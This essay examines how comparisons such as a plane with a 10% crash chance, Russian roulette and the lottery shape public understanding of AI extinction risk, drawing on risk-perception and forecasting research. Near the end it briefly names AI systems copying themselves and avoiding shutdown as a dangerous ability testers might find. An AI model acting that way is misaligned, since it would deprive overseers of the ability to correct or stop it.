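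Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested the manual's ranking of risk comparisons with over 200 New Jersey residents. Some read about the calm town, and others read about a dispute over a factory in their own town whose manager they did not know. Neither group's ratings matched the manual's ranking. Individuals ranked the comparisons so differently that a single ranking for the public may not exist. Most ratings were positive.

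*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) examined the inference that supposedly makes people angry by adding a sentence, for some participants, saying that the factory's risks should be acceptable to them. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) reports that the added sentence did not lower participants' ratings of the comparisons and increased their trust in the speaker. People who had not read it were just as likely to think that someone was trying to persuade them. A sceptic who mentions lightning therefore probably gains little by leaving out "so you shouldn't worry".

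The manual's warning may still be right for public meetings. Johnson also held two focus groups, whose 22 members disliked comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They wanted comparisons of similar things, such as tap water and bottled water. Johnson suggests that people may tolerate an unrelated comparison better on paper than face to face. Sandman accepts that later research did not support all the manual's conclusions, but he stands by its advice on the worst comparisons. In his view, they fail because they compare a risk that outrages people with one that doesn't.

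Slovic and his co-authors included an experiment in their reply that is more useful for the AI debate, because some participants also read an expert's objections to the risk comparison. They recruited 117 people through a newspaper advertisement to act as jurors in an imaginary trial over asbestos in a school. All of them read that three years at the school added a lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. A second group also saw a list of larger risks, such as 11 in a million from eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 in a million from smoking a pack a day for 20 years. A third group saw the list and then read the expert's criticism of it.

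| What jurors read | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk and the list of other risks | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk, the list and the criticism | 3.53 | 52% |

The critic argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, that a risk needs some benefit to justify it, and that schoolchildren, unlike smokers, had no choice. These objections completely cancelled the effect of the list. When Johnson repeated the experiment with older adults, the shifts went the same way but were smaller. There, the critic had less effect, or none, if the company's expert had already raised and answered the objections. Jurors' general beliefs about risk mattered much more than the list or the critic.

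Anyone who compares AI to lightning should therefore expect people to object that AI, unlike lightning, is being built by companies, and it helps to mention this difference first. Anyone who compares AI to a plane should also expect an objection and address the difference first. Johnson also found that people care much more about what is being done to reduce a risk than about its size, and neither comparison tells them what is being done.

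### How the gambles differ

Each familiar gamble has its own relations, and the table compares five of these gambles with AI development. In the table's lottery, players pick six numbers out of 49, which gives 13,983,816 possible combinations.

| | Lottery ticket | Die | Coin | Russian roulette | Flight | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 in 14 million for the jackpot | 1 in 6 for a given face | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 | Under 1 in a million for a real airliner, 1 in 10 in the analogy | Just over 1 in 10 within ten years (Hubinger) |
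| Are the odds known? | Yes, from the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from past flights | No |
| Possible gain | A fortune | Whatever the players bet | Whatever the players bet | None, or a bet | Arriving | Perhaps cures and great wealth |
| Consent | Buyers consent | Players consent | Players consent | A willing player consents | Passengers consent | Most people have had no say |
| Who decides? | The buyer | The players | The players | Whoever holds the gun | Airline, regulator and passenger | Companies and governments |
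| One play or many? | Many | Many | Many | One pull, or several | Many | Many new systems, but only one extinction |
| Can one walk away? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Before the trigger | Before take-off | Individuals can't, but governments might stop it |

Dice and coins have the fewest distracting associations, so they suit a speaker who only wants to explain the number. A ten-sided die, which many board-game players own, has exactly a 10% chance of landing on a one, while an ordinary die has about a 17% chance. The weakness of the comparison is that it doesn't convey the loss of life in a catastrophe.

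The flight resembles AI development more closely than the other analogies do. It offers a real benefit, experts build the machine, a regulator can ground it, and passengers depend on people they will never meet. But the probability is unfamiliar, because people know that airliners are very safe and have never seen an airline sell tickets for a flight with a 10% chance of crashing. The speaker changes only the probability and relies on listeners to know how they would react.

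### The plane argument

People who use the comparison often stop after asking whether the listener would board. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody should board a plane that has a 10% chance of crashing.
2. Developing AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone.
3. Developing AI is like boarding that plane in every way that matters to the decision.
4. Therefore AI development should stop.

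Someone who shares LeCun's estimate can agree that no one should board the plane and still reject the argument because they think the 10% figure is wrong. The version in which half the engineers expect a 10% chance of a crash has another weakness, since it rests on a survey question that only 162 researchers answered. The rest of this discussion assumes that the 10% figure is right.

The rule against boarding a plane with a 10% chance of a fatal crash holds for ordinary trips, but not for every trip. Let *L* be what passengers lose if they die and *G* what they gain by arriving, compared with staying at home. On average, the flight is worth taking if 0.9 × *G* is more than 0.1 × *L*, that is, if *G* is more than a ninth of *L*. Almost no holiday is worth a ninth of the rest of one's life. But a refugee escaping a massacre might sensibly board, and so might a patient with weeks to live who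 is flying to the only hospital with a cure.

Supporters of AI development think its benefits set it apart from an ordinary flight. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, by Mathias Sundin, points out that the survey behind the plane comparison also asked about good outcomes. On average, the 559 people who answered that question gave a 24% chance that human-level AI would be extremely good for humanity in the long run and a 14% chance that it would be extremely bad. Sundin writes that if the survey is to be taken seriously, one could just as well summarise it as a 50% chance of paradise.

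These averages are less reassuring than they seem. If we ignore the outcomes in between, a gamble with a 24% chance of a gain *G* and a 14% chance of a loss *L* is worth taking only if *G* is more than 0.14/0.24, or about 58%, of *L*. If *L* is the loss of everyone alive and all their descendants, *G* would have to be enormous.

A better reply to the objection about benefits is that the passengers could wait, since they would still arrive if the plane left after repairs. The risk should therefore be weighed against the gain from leaving now instead of later. For AI, this gain includes the lives of people who would die during the delay from diseases that an earlier AI might have cured. Losing them would be serious, but a far smaller loss than giving up all the benefits of AI. This reply also changes the conclusion from "stop" to "stop until the risk is much lower", though the two are the same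 in practice if nobody ever finds a way to make AI safe.

Critics also object that flights have crash records and AI has none. That affects how much to trust the 10%, but it isn't a reason to fly. Most passengers would not be reassured if Boeing's head of safety said that a new model had never flown and that the one-in-ten crash risk was only a personal guess. Aviation regulators put the burden on the manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers.

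Sundin goes further, objecting that there is no plane. He compares asking researchers about the dangers of superintelligence to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the risks of a jumbo jet. This was a fair point about the 2022 survey, but it has weakened since then because AI systems have made what Axios calls breathtaking leaps in autonomy and in their ability to speed up AI research. It also doesn't affect the Axios version of the comparison, in which the danger lies in the next generation of aircraft. A safety chief who doesn't know how to make that generation safe has good reason to say so before anyone builds it.

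The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may build AI anyway. A passenger who stays at the gate is safe, but a company that stops developing AI is still exposed to the risk from everyone else's. Suppose that the total risk is 10% and that it would be 9% if one company stopped. Stopping would then lower that company's risk by only one percentage point, while a passenger facing a 10% risk could avoid almost all of it by not boarding. If the company is more careful than its rivals, stopping might even increase the risk.

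The flight analogy can be defended as an argument aimed at regulators, not passengers. A regulator can ground every plane in the country at once, so no airline loses customers to a reckless competitor. But no country can ground another's planes, and an AI disaster abroad could kill people at home. The argument therefore also has to assume that enough governments would stop AI development together or could make the others stop, and the comparison with flying is no evidence for or against that.

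Some people who use the comparison would say that these objections don't apply to them, because they mean only to remind listeners how much risk people normally accept. They are right that one in ten is far above that level, so developers have to explain why AI deserves an exception.

They can add that passengers are free to refuse a flight, while most people alive have had no chance to refuse AI. The critic in the asbestos trial argued that a risk people cannot refuse has to meet a stricter standard. In this respect, the comparison to a plane makes AI look better than it is.

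The plane comparison shows that a 10% risk of extinction would be unacceptable without a very strong reason. To conclude that development should stop, one also has to think that the benefits can wait and that enough rivals would stop too. Amodei, whose own estimate is at least as high as Hubinger's 10%, evidently already knows that the risk is high. He disagrees with people who want a pause about the other two points, which the comparison does little to settle.

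### Russian roulette and the price of a bullet

The roulette version replaces the flight with a game of Russian roulette. The speaker argues that nobody should pull the trigger, and that AI companies are pulling it and should stop. This argument is shorter than the plane argument because it leaves out the benefits, so anyone who expects AI to cure diseases will reject it. A speaker could add a large prize for the player, but the comparison would then be much less persuasive.

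Consent matters more than the probability in Russell's version. Aiming a revolver with one bullet in its hundred chambers at a stranger and pulling the trigger is outrageous, even though the chance of killing them is only 1%. So the comparison still works on listeners who think 10% is too high an estimate. It stops working when the probability is low enough, since everyone who drives a car imposes a tiny risk on pedestrians and people don't consider that outrageous.

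Russian roulette can also mislead people about how surviving so far affects future risk. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance of the gun firing stays at 1 in 6. Without a new spin, it rises to 1 in 5 after one safe pull, then 1 in 4, and the sixth pull is certain to fire. A listener who thinks of each new AI model as a pull may conclude that the danger stays the same or that it must be growing, but neither conclusion follows. Harmless models are some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, though the next one is also more powerful.

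The economist Richard Zeckhauser used Russian roulette for a puzzle about how much people would pay to reduce a risk. Suppose you have to play with a six-chamber revolver, and you can first pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel that they would pay more if the gun held one bullet than if it held four. Under the standard theory of rational choice, they should pay more if it held four, provided that money has no value to them after death.

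To see why, let *w* be your wealth and *u*(*w*) the value to you of being alive with that wealth, and count death as zero. With one bullet you survive with probability 5/6, and if you pay *x* you survive for certain. The most you should pay is the *x* for which

*u*(*w* − *x*) = 5/6 × *u*(*w*).

With four bullets, paying *y* raises your chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6, so the most you should pay is the *y* for which

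3/6 × *u*(*w* − *y*) = 2/6 × *u*(*w*), or *u*(*w* − *y*) = 2/3 × *u*(*w*).

Two-thirds is less than five-sixths, so *y* leaves you worse off than *x* does. You should therefore pay more when there are four bullets, because you will probably die before you can spend your money, which makes it worth little to you. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the puzzle to illustrate how strongly people prefer eliminating a risk to reducing it.

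The theory fits human extinction better than it fits the game, because a player with children can leave them money that still has value, while extinction leaves no heirs. By the same calculation, someone who could cut the risk of extinction from 10% to zero should give up at most a tenth of *u*(*w*), while someone who could cut it from 90% to 80% should give up as much as half. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose estimates are that high, should therefore be willing to sacrifice far more than Hubinger for the same ten-point reduction.

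If people feel about extinction as they do about bullets in Russian roulette, they will prefer a plan that cuts the risk from 10% to zero over one that cuts it from 50% to 40%, although each saves 800 million lives in expectation. A plan to "eliminate" the risk would also sound far better to them than one that halves it. Few campaigners could honestly promise that an AI proposal would reduce the risk to zero, so one who talks about removing the last bullet is probably overselling.

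### The lottery as reassurance

A sceptic might call extinction from AI about as likely as winning the lottery. If the sceptic puts the risk at one in a million, the comparison understates it, since that chance is about 14 times the chance of matching six numbers out of 49. A bigger problem is that people often win lotteries because so many play. If players buy 14 million tickets with random numbers, the chance that at least one wins the jackpot is about 63%. Listeners who have seen winners on the news may carry over the idea that somebody always wins, but extinction would be a single event for all of humanity, with no equivalent of the other players.

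People also buy lottery tickets knowing they will almost certainly lose, because they think a tiny chance is worth paying for when the prize is large enough. A listener could reasonably apply the same thought to extinction and decide that it is worth spending some money to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything.

A sceptic may do better to compare the risk to drawing a ball from a jar than to winning the lottery. In Barilli and colleagues' experiment, imagining the draw of a winning ball made even a lottery win seem less likely. One red ball among a million white ones gives the right odds, and it doesn't remind people of winners they have seen on the news. A sceptic should still explain that even a small chance of extinction matters. If the odds were those of the jackpot, the expected number of deaths would be about 570, roughly as many people as one of the largest airliners carries.

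## Allowing for dread and other feelings the comparison stirs

The chance of being shot when pulling the trigger in Russian roulette is 1 in 6, the same as the chance of rolling a six on a die, but only the gun frightens people. A speaker who chooses a comparison for its odds therefore also affects how the audience feels. Psychologists have measured such feelings since the 1970s, and some think strong feelings make people pay less attention to the odds.

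### How psychologists measure dread

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why people tolerate some dangers and not others. They asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death or injury follows, how well the people at risk understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how often a mishap is fatal.

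Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. Some of them also judged each item's risk of causing death, giving the least risky item a 10 and scoring the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. The order of the 30 items had changed little since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Many of the nine scales overlap. For example, people tend to dread hazards they find hard to control. Factor analysis finds scales whose ratings rise and fall together and combines them into fewer scores. In the 2013 data, two scores accounted for 84% of the variation. One, which researchers call unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood. The other, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed.

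The characteristics grouped with dread have varied somewhat between studies. In 1978, the second factor mainly reflected how often mishaps were fatal, while consent and control were part of the unknown factor. Later studies, including those Paul Slovic summarised in 1987 and the 2013 study, grouped lack of control with dread. The 1978 and 2013 samples were both small, so Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough impressions.

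AI was not among the 30 items. The last column of the table shows where extinction by AI would fall, based on how people who warn about it describe it.

| Average rating, 2013 (1 to 7) | Motor vehicles | Commercial flights | Handguns | Nuclear power | Extinction by AI, going by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.1 | High, since most people have no say |
| Controllable by the person at risk | 4.4 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | Very low |
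| Kills many people at once | 4.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | The maximum |
| Dreaded | 2.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Depends on the listener |
| Fatal when something goes wrong | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.7 | The maximum |
| Risk of death (least risky item = 10) | 50 | 34 | 77 | 64 | Depends on the listener |

On this description, extinction by AI resembles nuclear power more than driving. But someone who hears "AI" and thinks of the chatbot on their phone may see it as voluntary and easy to switch off, and feel no dread.

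People also don't always rate the hazards they dread more as riskier. Commercial aviation had the second-highest dread score of the 30 items, yet people judged it less likely to kill than motor vehicles. Across all the items, perceived risk rose with the dread score and fell about as steeply with the unknown score, because the hazards people rated most dangerous, such as handguns and smoking, are familiar. Extinction by AI would probably score high on both dread and the unknown, so we can't tell from these results whether people would rate it as more or less dangerous than nuclear power.

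The plane comparison evokes some dread, even though people know that flying is safe. Part of the reaction to "would you board?" may be to planes themselves, and that part would be weaker if the question were about driving a car with the same 10% chance of a fatal crash.

### The price of avoiding a shock

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while barely noticing how likely it is. It can occur even when people have the exact probability, unlike the severity effect, which changes how people read a probability word.

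The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). In one experiment, people said what they would pay to avoid an imagined study that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010), the median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid it. Probability affected people's prices far more when the possible outcome was a $20 penalty.

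The explanation in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* builds on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people don't use a probability *p* directly. They use a decision weight *w*(*p*), which is too high for small probabilities, too low for large ones and fairly flat in between. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the curve is flatter still when the outcome arouses strong feelings. A simple version of the curve is

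*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>γ</sup> / (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>),

where γ measures how sensitive a person is to probability. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ approaches zero, every probability between 0 and 100% gets a weight of about one half.

The shock prices give a rough estimate of γ. If people pay in proportion to the weight, the ratio of the two prices is 99<sup>γ</sup>, which equals 10/7 when γ is about 0.08. The curve then gives a weight of 41% to a 1% chance, 46% to a 10% chance and 50% to a 50% chance. Someone who felt this way about extinction would see little difference between a 1% and a 50% risk.

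Rottenstreich and Hsee's results have not all held up. In another of their experiments, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when each had only a 1% chance, 70% did. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this experiment with 7,218 people. They found that 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat any part of the paper. That attempt did not include the imagined shocks.

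*A shocking experiment* (2007), in which people chose between lotteries whose outcomes were real electric shocks, also counts against the idea. The weighting curve that fitted their choices was similar to the one earlier studies had found for losing money, so people apparently distorted the probabilities no more for pain than for money. The prices of $7 and $10 may therefore reflect how people answer a hypothetical question more than how they react to danger.

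### Side effects and matching sums of money

The better evidence for probability neglect comes from *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014). In this study, 40 Swiss students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, each of which might cause one side effect. They also made the same choices with each side effect replaced by the sum they had named for it.

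Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 francs to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs with the fever drug and 2.50 francs with the insomnia drug, so a student who considers the probabilities should choose the insomnia drug. A student who considers only the worst possible outcome will choose the fever drug.

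When the students chose between sums of money, the first approach best fitted the choices of 60% of them, and the second best fitted those of 5%. When they chose between side effects, the shares were 30% and 45%. On average, students reversed nearly half of their choices between the two versions, although they had set the prices themselves. In a later study with 96 students, the worst-outcome approach fitted the choices of 76% for side effects and 21% for money.

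In that study, students had to click on boxes on a screen to see the probabilities and outcomes. They looked at probabilities about 5.5 times per choice when money was at stake and 4 times when side effects were, so they did not ignore probabilities when choosing between side effects. They also looked at outcomes less often in the side-effect choices, though the drop was smaller. A version of prospect theory with a flatter curve explained these choices about as well as assuming that the students ignored probabilities completely.

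Pachur and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people waiting for an electric shock had the same heart rates whether its chance was 50% or 100%. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the fear people feel while facing a risk from the feelings they expect to have once they know the outcome. Extinction would leave nobody to feel regret afterwards, so the fear people feel now may matter more than it does for most risks.

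Strong feelings are only one possible explanation. *Valuing Money and Things* suggests that people can easily combine a probability with a sum of money because both are numbers, whereas a fever or a kiss is not a number. Extinction isn't a number either, so if this explanation is right, giving listeners the 800 million expected deaths beside the 10% may help. If the cause is fear, the extra number will probably help less.

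### What this predicts for roulette and the lottery

These experiments used side effects, shocks, kisses and money, so they offer only predictions about AI comparisons. The main prediction is that comparing AI risk to Russian roulette will raise concern and also make people less sensitive to the difference between estimates. If listeners react mostly to the gun, a revolver with a hundred chambers will worry them about equally whether it holds one, ten or fifty bullets, and they will react in much the same way to a researcher who says 1%, to Hubinger and to Irving.

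Listeners would then also undervalue reductions in risk. On the weights calculated from the shock prices, cutting the risk from 50% to 10% feels like about the same improvement as cutting it from 10% to 1%, although the first cut is more than four times as large. This would be bad for campaigners as well as sceptics, because people frightened by a revolver analogy may see little point in a law that removes most of the risk.

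The prediction could fail because a revolver makes the odds unusually clear, and people can count bullets more easily than they can picture a 10% chance of insomnia. Listeners who see two versions side by side, one with one bullet and one with ten, would probably notice the difference whatever they feel about guns. A speaker who wants to convey both the alarm and the number could therefore describe two revolvers with different numbers of bullets.

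The lottery has the opposite problem, because winning is pleasant. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) reports two studies that repeated an experiment from 2000 on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging risks and benefits by an overall feeling of liking or disliking. In the original, people who learned that a technology had greater benefits judged its risks to be lower, and those who learned that it had greater risks judged its benefits to be lower. The new studies again found a strong link of this kind across three technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no link between judgments of risk and benefit across their 30 items, but different people made the two judgments, so one person's feelings could not affect both answers.

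A sceptic who compares extinction to a jackpot might therefore make AI seem safer by evoking the pleasant thought of winning as well as the long odds. This prediction is weaker than the one about roulette, because people in these experiments read about the technology itself, and a pleasant feeling about lottery tickets may not spread to AI. The thought that somebody always wins would instead make AI seem more dangerous. Pachur and colleagues also found that pleasant outcomes can distract people from the odds. When their participants chose between raffles for hotel extras such as a sea view, 39% seemed to look only at the better prize, compared with 4% when they chose between matching sums of money.

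### Extinction and near-extinction

The outcome used in a comparison also affects how bad people think AI extinction would be. A plane crash kills everyone on board, but their families and the rest of the world live on.

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, and that they would be wrong, because only the third ends humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Participants first ranked the outcomes, and large majorities put extinction last. Those who gave the expected ranking then said whether the difference was greater between no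 catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

Other groups answered variants of the question. One was asked about a catastrophe that killed zebras, and another about one that made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could recover from a disaster that spared some people but would have no future after extinction. A fourth read that, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of each group that thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater.

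| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims, and 80% of humanity is nearly as many victims as all of it. *Music, pandas, and muggers* (Hsee and Rottenstreich, 2004) explains such judgments by arguing that the amount of something keeps making a difference when people value it by calculation, but soon stops mattering much when they value it by feeling. If people respond to extinction by feeling, they may be almost as insensitive to the number of deaths as to the probability.

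Most people's answer may be reasonable. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to see the first step as the greater one. Describing a very good future changes the scenario, so the 77% were answering a different question. The reminder that nobody is left to recover after extinction is fairer, because it adds only something true by definition. A speaker who uses the plane comparison can include that reminder in a sentence. Without it, most listeners will probably hear "a 10% chance of extinction" as a 10% chance of a terrible disaster, and some will miss why the speaker said "extinction".

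People also seem to need a high probability of extinction before they make preventing it the top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans how likely extinction from any cause was within a hundred years, and how likely it would have to be this century for preventing it to be society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. Among 143 people in China, they were 15% and 40%. Because these answers are percentages, they may depend on the question as heavily as the Forecasting Research Institute's did. But if they are roughly right, a typical American who accepted Hubinger's 10% would still not make preventing extinction the top priority.

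In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who had not thought about the city. But they were no more willing to favour preventing extinction over healthcare or education. A short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%.

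This does not look like the panic that probability neglect would predict. Perhaps the word "extinction" arouses little feeling because nobody has seen one. Coleman and colleagues call it unprecedented and abstract, and they suspect that people's priorities are relatively fixed. If the word does arouse little feeling, the Russian roulette analogy may supply the missing fear. Whether that is good depends on whether dread is a reasonable guide.

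### Whether dread is a mistake

Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks that strong emotions can make people neglect probability entirely. His opening example is the aftermath of terrorism, when some Americans rushed to get an anthrax antibiotic that most experts thought they did not need. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, he and Zeckhauser argue that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of precautions and so overreact harmfully, both in private life and in politics.

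The ratings of nuclear power seem to support them. Car crashes kill far more people than nuclear power does, yet the Americans in the 2013 study scored nuclear power at 64 and motor vehicles at 50. They were asked to consider the risk of dying, so they can't easily defend their scores by saying they were judging something else, such as fairness. They could say they were thinking of accidents that have not happened yet.

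Others answer that dread reflects things that ought to matter but that a count of expected deaths leaves out. One is consent, which the critic in the asbestos trial raised on behalf of the schoolchildren, and another is whether the victims can protect themselves. A disaster that kills everyone at once also leaves nobody to rebuild, unlike the same number of deaths spread over centuries.

Each side seems right about a different part of the decision. Consent, control and the chance of recovery affect how bad an outcome is, so they are good reasons to accept less risk from AI than from driving, but they don't make the outcome more likely. Listeners make a mistake when their dread of extinction leads them to conclude that it must be probable, or to stop caring whether the chance is 10% or one in a million.

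Sunstein and Zeckhauser's claim that people overreact also rests on the observation that most terrible events are very unlikely. A public that feared AI as much as a loaded gun would be overreacting if the sceptics' estimate of one in a million is right, but not if Hubinger's 10% is. In that case, the greater danger would be that people feel too little, or so much that they give up.

A speaker can separate the probability from the reasons for dread by using a dull comparison for the number and stating the reasons in plain words: "The chance is one in ten, like rolling a one on a ten-sided die. If it happens, nobody survives to recover, and most of the people at risk never agreed to it." This is less exciting than a comparison to Russian roulette, but listeners who disagree can tell whether they dispute the probability or the reasons for dread.

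## Saying how uncertain the odds are

Anyone can check the odds of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers by opening the cylinder. The odds of an AI catastrophe can't be checked this way, so Hubinger can put them above 10% and LeCun below 0.01% without either being able to prove the other wrong. A speaker who compares an AI estimate to a gamble should therefore add that the AI odds are uncertain.

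### Chance and lack of knowledge

In 2011 Barack Obama ordered a raid on a compound in Pakistan where intelligence agents suspected Osama bin Laden was living. He later said he had worried that bin Laden might not be there, which he called "a 55/45 situation", and that the operation could fail through bad luck.

Fox and Ulkumen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, use the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. If soldiers could repeat the raid many times, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Bin Laden either was in the compound or wasn't, and better information would have settled the question.

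Even young children seem to treat an outcome that is still undecided differently from one that is decided but hidden. In one experiment, children aged four to six had to guess whether an orange or a green block would come out of a bag, and put trays under coloured doors to catch it. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put trays under both doors. Once the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most chose a single door.

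Adults tend to say "I am 80% sure" to describe their own knowledge and "there is an 80% chance" to describe events that vary from one occasion to the next. Fox and Ulkumen report that listeners who hear "chance" more often assume the speaker is thinking of how often something has happened, such as how often each of two teams has won, while those who hear "sure" more often assume the speaker is thinking of the particular match.

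"A 10% chance that AI causes human extinction" can sound like a frequency, and a comparison with Russian roulette makes it sound more like one. Listeners may conclude that somebody has worked out the odds and that further study is pointless, because nobody can learn to predict a fair spin of the cylinder. But Hubinger's 10% probably reflects mostly a lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. Nobody knows yet whether engineers can make a far more capable AI do what people intend, but the answer depends largely on facts about the technology rather than on chance.

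"I'm 10% sure that AI will kill everyone" is odd English, but "my best guess is 10%" means the same thing. Hubinger's wording, "I personally think", was similar, but the headlines changed it to a "more than 10% chance".

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown odds differently. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball from either urn, and win a prize if the colour matches. Most people strongly prefer the fifty-fifty urn, whichever colour they name.

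No estimate of the mystery urn's contents can justify preferring the fifty-fifty urn for bets on both red and black. Let *r* be the probability you give to drawing red from the mystery urn. If you prefer the fifty-fifty urn when you bet on red, you must think that *r* < 1/2. If you also prefer it when you bet on black, you must think that 1 − *r* < 1/2, which means *r* > 1/2, and *r* can't be both. People who prefer the fifty-fifty urn for both bets are avoiding the unknown odds themselves, which is called ambiguity aversion.

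The habit depends on people noticing their own ignorance. When Fox and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked two groups to price a bet on one urn each, the preference shrank or disappeared. In another experiment, people without financial training became more reluctant to bet on a stock's future price after learning that financial analysts and economics PhD students faced the same choice. Hearing about the other groups reminded them how little they knew about the stock, though it was no harder to predict than before.

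Someone who hears only "10%" will probably treat it like any other 10%, while someone who hears that experts disagree about the number is more likely to notice that it is uncertain. How that second person will respond is harder to predict, because it is unclear which choice about AI counts as the bet. Some people may want to stop development until the odds are known, and others may decide that a warning with unknown odds isn't worth acting on.

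### A revolver that nobody has opened

A speaker can make the roulette comparison reflect uncertain odds by describing a revolver that nobody has managed to open, so nobody knows how many chambers it has or how many bullets it holds. People who have studied it from the outside disagree about the chance that it will fire, and one of them estimates 10%.

Suppose the revolver was picked at random from ten identical-looking guns, nine of them empty and one with every chamber loaded. The chance of dying on the first pull is 10%, the same as with one bullet in ten chambers. Someone who has to pull the trigger once has no reason to prefer either gun, so not knowing the odds is no reason to relax.

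The two cases differ if the player pulls again or can look first. With one bullet in ten chambers and a spin before each pull, the chance of being shot within ten pulls is 65%. With a gun from the table, it stays at 10%, because a single click proves that the gun is empty. A player who could look inside the gun from the table would also avoid the whole risk. So when most of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, finding out more before acting can be very valuable. For AI, this holds only to the extent that researchers can check for the danger in advance, and some dangers may appear only once a system is powerful enough to cause them.

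### How far forecasters disagree

The best-known measure of disagreement about the odds comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. In the Russian roulette analogy, these odds are one bullet in about 260 chambers and one in about 33.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the discussion lasted four months and the organisers rewarded people for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they would not soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the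 long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that after eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. These estimates include a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some of that small change had nothing to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed it to the attention policymakers and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

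Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

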